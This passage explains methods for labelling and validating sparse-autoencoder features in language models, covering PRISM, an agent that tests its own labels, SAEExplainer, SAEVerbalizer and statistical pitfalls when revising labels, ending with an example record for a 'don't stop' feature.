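A feature with more than one meaning can be given several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for doing this. It collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, uses an embedding model to sort them into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster from the 20 texts in it that activate the feature most strongly. A neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had called "possibly monosemantic" received labels about numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

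PRISM's evaluation used the AUC of Kopf and colleagues, adapted to text. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for the single labels of Bills and colleagues. PRISM isn't trained on this score, but picking the best of five labels raises it even when the labels are wrong. With labels taken from other features, the best of five still averaged 0.65, which is a fairer baseline for the 0.85 than the 0.64 is. The average over all five PRISM labels was also 0.65, hardly above the older single labels. On SAE features, the best of five did no better than a rival method's single label (0.57 against 0.57 on GPT-2 small, 0.54 against 0.58 on Gemma).

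The clusters come from the top 1% of activations, so they can miss meanings that appear only at lower strengths. The number of clusters is also fixed, so a feature for units of time gets five labels that mostly repeat one another. After removing duplicates, a tester should measure sensitivity for each concept separately and specificity for the whole list. Adding a concept can never lower the list's specificity, so a long enough list will cover almost any feature, and the tester can identify the entries that don't belong only from the separate sensitivity figures.

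**Describing the output.** An expert in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study described one feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for delphi's description of the input. The right test for a label that describes output is steering, not detection. Such a label can be based on the tokens the feature promotes, as in the output-based methods described earlier, or on the text that follows the activation. The forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* gives the example of a feature labelled "say a capital", whose strongest activations always come just before the name of a capital.

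**Leaving the feature unlabelled.** The same post examines a feature whose three strongest texts are about selling goods on Redbubble. The fourth is from a honey shop, the seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. Restricting the label "Redbubble" to strong activations would cover only three texts, and widening it to online shops would still not cover the text about the bandit. Unless longer excerpts reveal a pattern, "no label found" is the most accurate entry. The entry should also list the failed labels and their scores, so that readers know someone tried to label the feature.

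This feature may not be typical. The post tested labels for 40 features, and they scored close to chance. Each label was written from the five texts that activated its feature most strongly, then tested on the next ten. Labels usually do well on texts that near the top of the range, so the test itself may have been faulty, as the post acknowledges.

### Agents that test their own labels

Revising labels by hand is slow, so Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to do it. The agent, a language model with tools, reads texts from the feature's whole activation range and proposes a label. It then writes texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ in one element, and edge cases meant to expose errors in the label. For a feature that seemed to be about video, it wrote sentences about music videos. These didn't activate the feature, which showed that the feature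 concerned recorded evidence. The agent can also steer the feature and check the label's score at any time. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

The researchers compared it with delphi and with human experts, who could test prompts and steer features on Neuronpedia. The average scores on 27 features were:

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
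| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. The first figure is for detection alone and the others are means of all three scores, so the gap is smaller than it looks.)

While revising its labels, the agent could check the same scores it was judged by, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both wrote and scored the labels. Even with these advantages, the agent only came close to delphi. It rarely used the steering tool, because describing an output effect didn't raise its score, and its labels came to resemble delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both.

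Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the SAE's features, not the labels, are the limiting factor. But on the "so far" feature, delphi's label scored 97.5% and the expert's fuller label scored 59%, which suggests that something other than the feature limited the expert's score. Another expert label scored below chance on both detection and fuzzing, though it was accurate in manual tests. However, the researchers judged the experts' labels better by their own criteria. A more convincing comparison would have blinded raters apply both sets of labels to new texts that include hard negatives.

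### Training a model to write better labels

*SAEExplainer* uses the test to train a language model that writes labels. The model receives a feature's decoder direction and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each feature in a new set. A second model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Further training makes the first model more likely to write labels with high rewards, and a second round repeats the process with the improved model.

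For the Dart feature described earlier, a text written from Neuronpedia's label did not activate the feature. A text written from the new label reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's stored examples. In the paper's other case, a text written from the published label, about verbs ending in "-s", also did not activate the feature. The new label for that feature was film titles containing the word "Hates".

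Beating the stored maximum doesn't prove that a label is better, although the paper treats it as confirmation. The Dart text packs five or six terms from the label into one sentence, which ordinary text rarely does. The reward also doesn't count activating texts that the label leaves out, so it can favour a label that is too narrow. If the "Hates" feature also fires on "hates" in ordinary sentences, the film label could earn a high reward and still have poor specificity.

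The paper compares the new labels with several alternatives, including labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two layers of each of three models. The new labels did best in all six layers on generative accuracy, which measures whether texts written from a label activate the feature, but this metric is nearly the same as the training reward. On the output score, where a judge matches the label to steered text, they did best in five of the six layers, by one to eight percentage points. This is better evidence because the reward involves no steering. All the test features were new to the model, so it can't have memorised their labels, but it may have learned to write whatever the reward favours.

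In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also train a model to write labels from decoder directions, but without activation feedback. They train it on Neuronpedia labels that a language model has filtered for quality, then measure how often its labels agree with other filtered Neuronpedia labels. The best version agreed on 52.3% of features in the main test set, 56.1% in a set with stricter filtering, and 80.5% in a strictly filtered set of features with low index numbers. An untrained model agreed on less than 3%, so the decoder direction carries usable information.

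Here the training target and the test both come from Neuronpedia, so a model that repeated its typical mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The filter also removes features whose published labels look unreliable, which are the ones that most need a new label. The method is still an easy way to get a second opinion. For a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", it produced "forever", and the token with the strongest activation was always that word. Testing whether the feature activates on sentences with "eternal" and "enduring" would show which label is right.

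### Why a revised label needs fresh texts

If a tester rewrites a label to remove its errors on a set of texts, its score on those texts will improve whether or not the new label is more accurate. For example, suppose a feature labeled "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short" and "snow". Adding "except 'short' and 'snow'" to the label removes those two errors, but the tester can only find out whether there are others by testing the label on new words.

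Trying many versions has a similar effect even if nobody reads the errors. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once tried 45 rewordings in a row for a gain of 2%. Suppose that 45 labels are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 73%, and that the tester scores each on 100 texts. One score has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, and the highest of 45 independent scores is typically about 2.2 standard errors above the average:

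73% + 2.2 × 4.4% ≈ 83%

Rewordings tested on the same texts share many of their errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but a gain of 2% could easily be luck.

The remedy is to divide the documents into three sets: one for writing the label, one for finding its errors and comparing revisions, and one for the final test. If the label fails the final test and the tester revises it again, the documents from that test move to the second set, and the revised label needs new documents for its final test.

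Adding texts and rechecking until the label passes also produces false passes. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) addresses this problem in tests that ablate features. The method keeps a running measure of evidence. If the feature has no effect, the measure's expected value is at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks. This guarantee covers stopping early on a fixed claim, but not rewriting the claim and counting the old texts again.

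### A record for the "don't stop" feature

The record below uses invented figures to show what information should accompany a published label. The tester used the earlier 10-million-token corpus to revise the label, then tested both versions on 50 million tokens from other documents.

| Item | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" |
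| Texts used to write it | The 20 strongest | Texts from every activation decile, plus silent texts containing "stop" |
| Test corpus | 50 million tokens of web text | The same |
| Sampling for the error rates | All 520 activations and all 5,100 uses of "stop" | The same |
| Activations without the concept (1 − specificity) | 0 of 520 (0%) | 30 of 520 (6%), all on "won't stop" |
| Uses of the concept that leave the feature silent (1 − sensitivity) | 4,580 of 5,100 (90%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
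| Activations that fit, strongest decile | 52 of 52 | 52 of 52 |
| Activations that fit, weakest decile | 52 of 52 | 26 of 52 |
| Detection, mean of five draws | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Control: shuffled label | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Control: best explanation-free rule | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Steering, 30 neutral prompts, three labels to choose from | Not run | Judge correct on 11 (10 with a random direction) |
| Claim | Fires on "stop" | Fires on "stop" after these two words; no claim about output |

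Each detection draw has 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating texts, half of which contain "stop". With the first label, the scorer accepts all the activating texts but also the 50 non-activating texts that contain "stop", so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1.00 + 0.50) = 0.75. A full record would also name the model, layer, SAE, explainer and scorer, and give the range over the five draws, in line with van der Ben and colleagues' checklist.

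In the old corpus, the feature fired only after "don't" and "can't", but the new one also has 30 activations on "won't stop". These are mostly weak, which is why only half of the lowest decile fits the revised label. Adding "won't" to the label would reduce the first error rate to zero on these texts, but the change is based on those same texts. The tester would also have to count how often the feature fails to fire on "won't stop" before claiming that the wider label is as sensitive as the current one. Until someone tests the wider label on another set of documents, the record should keep the current label and list "won't stop" as a known exception.
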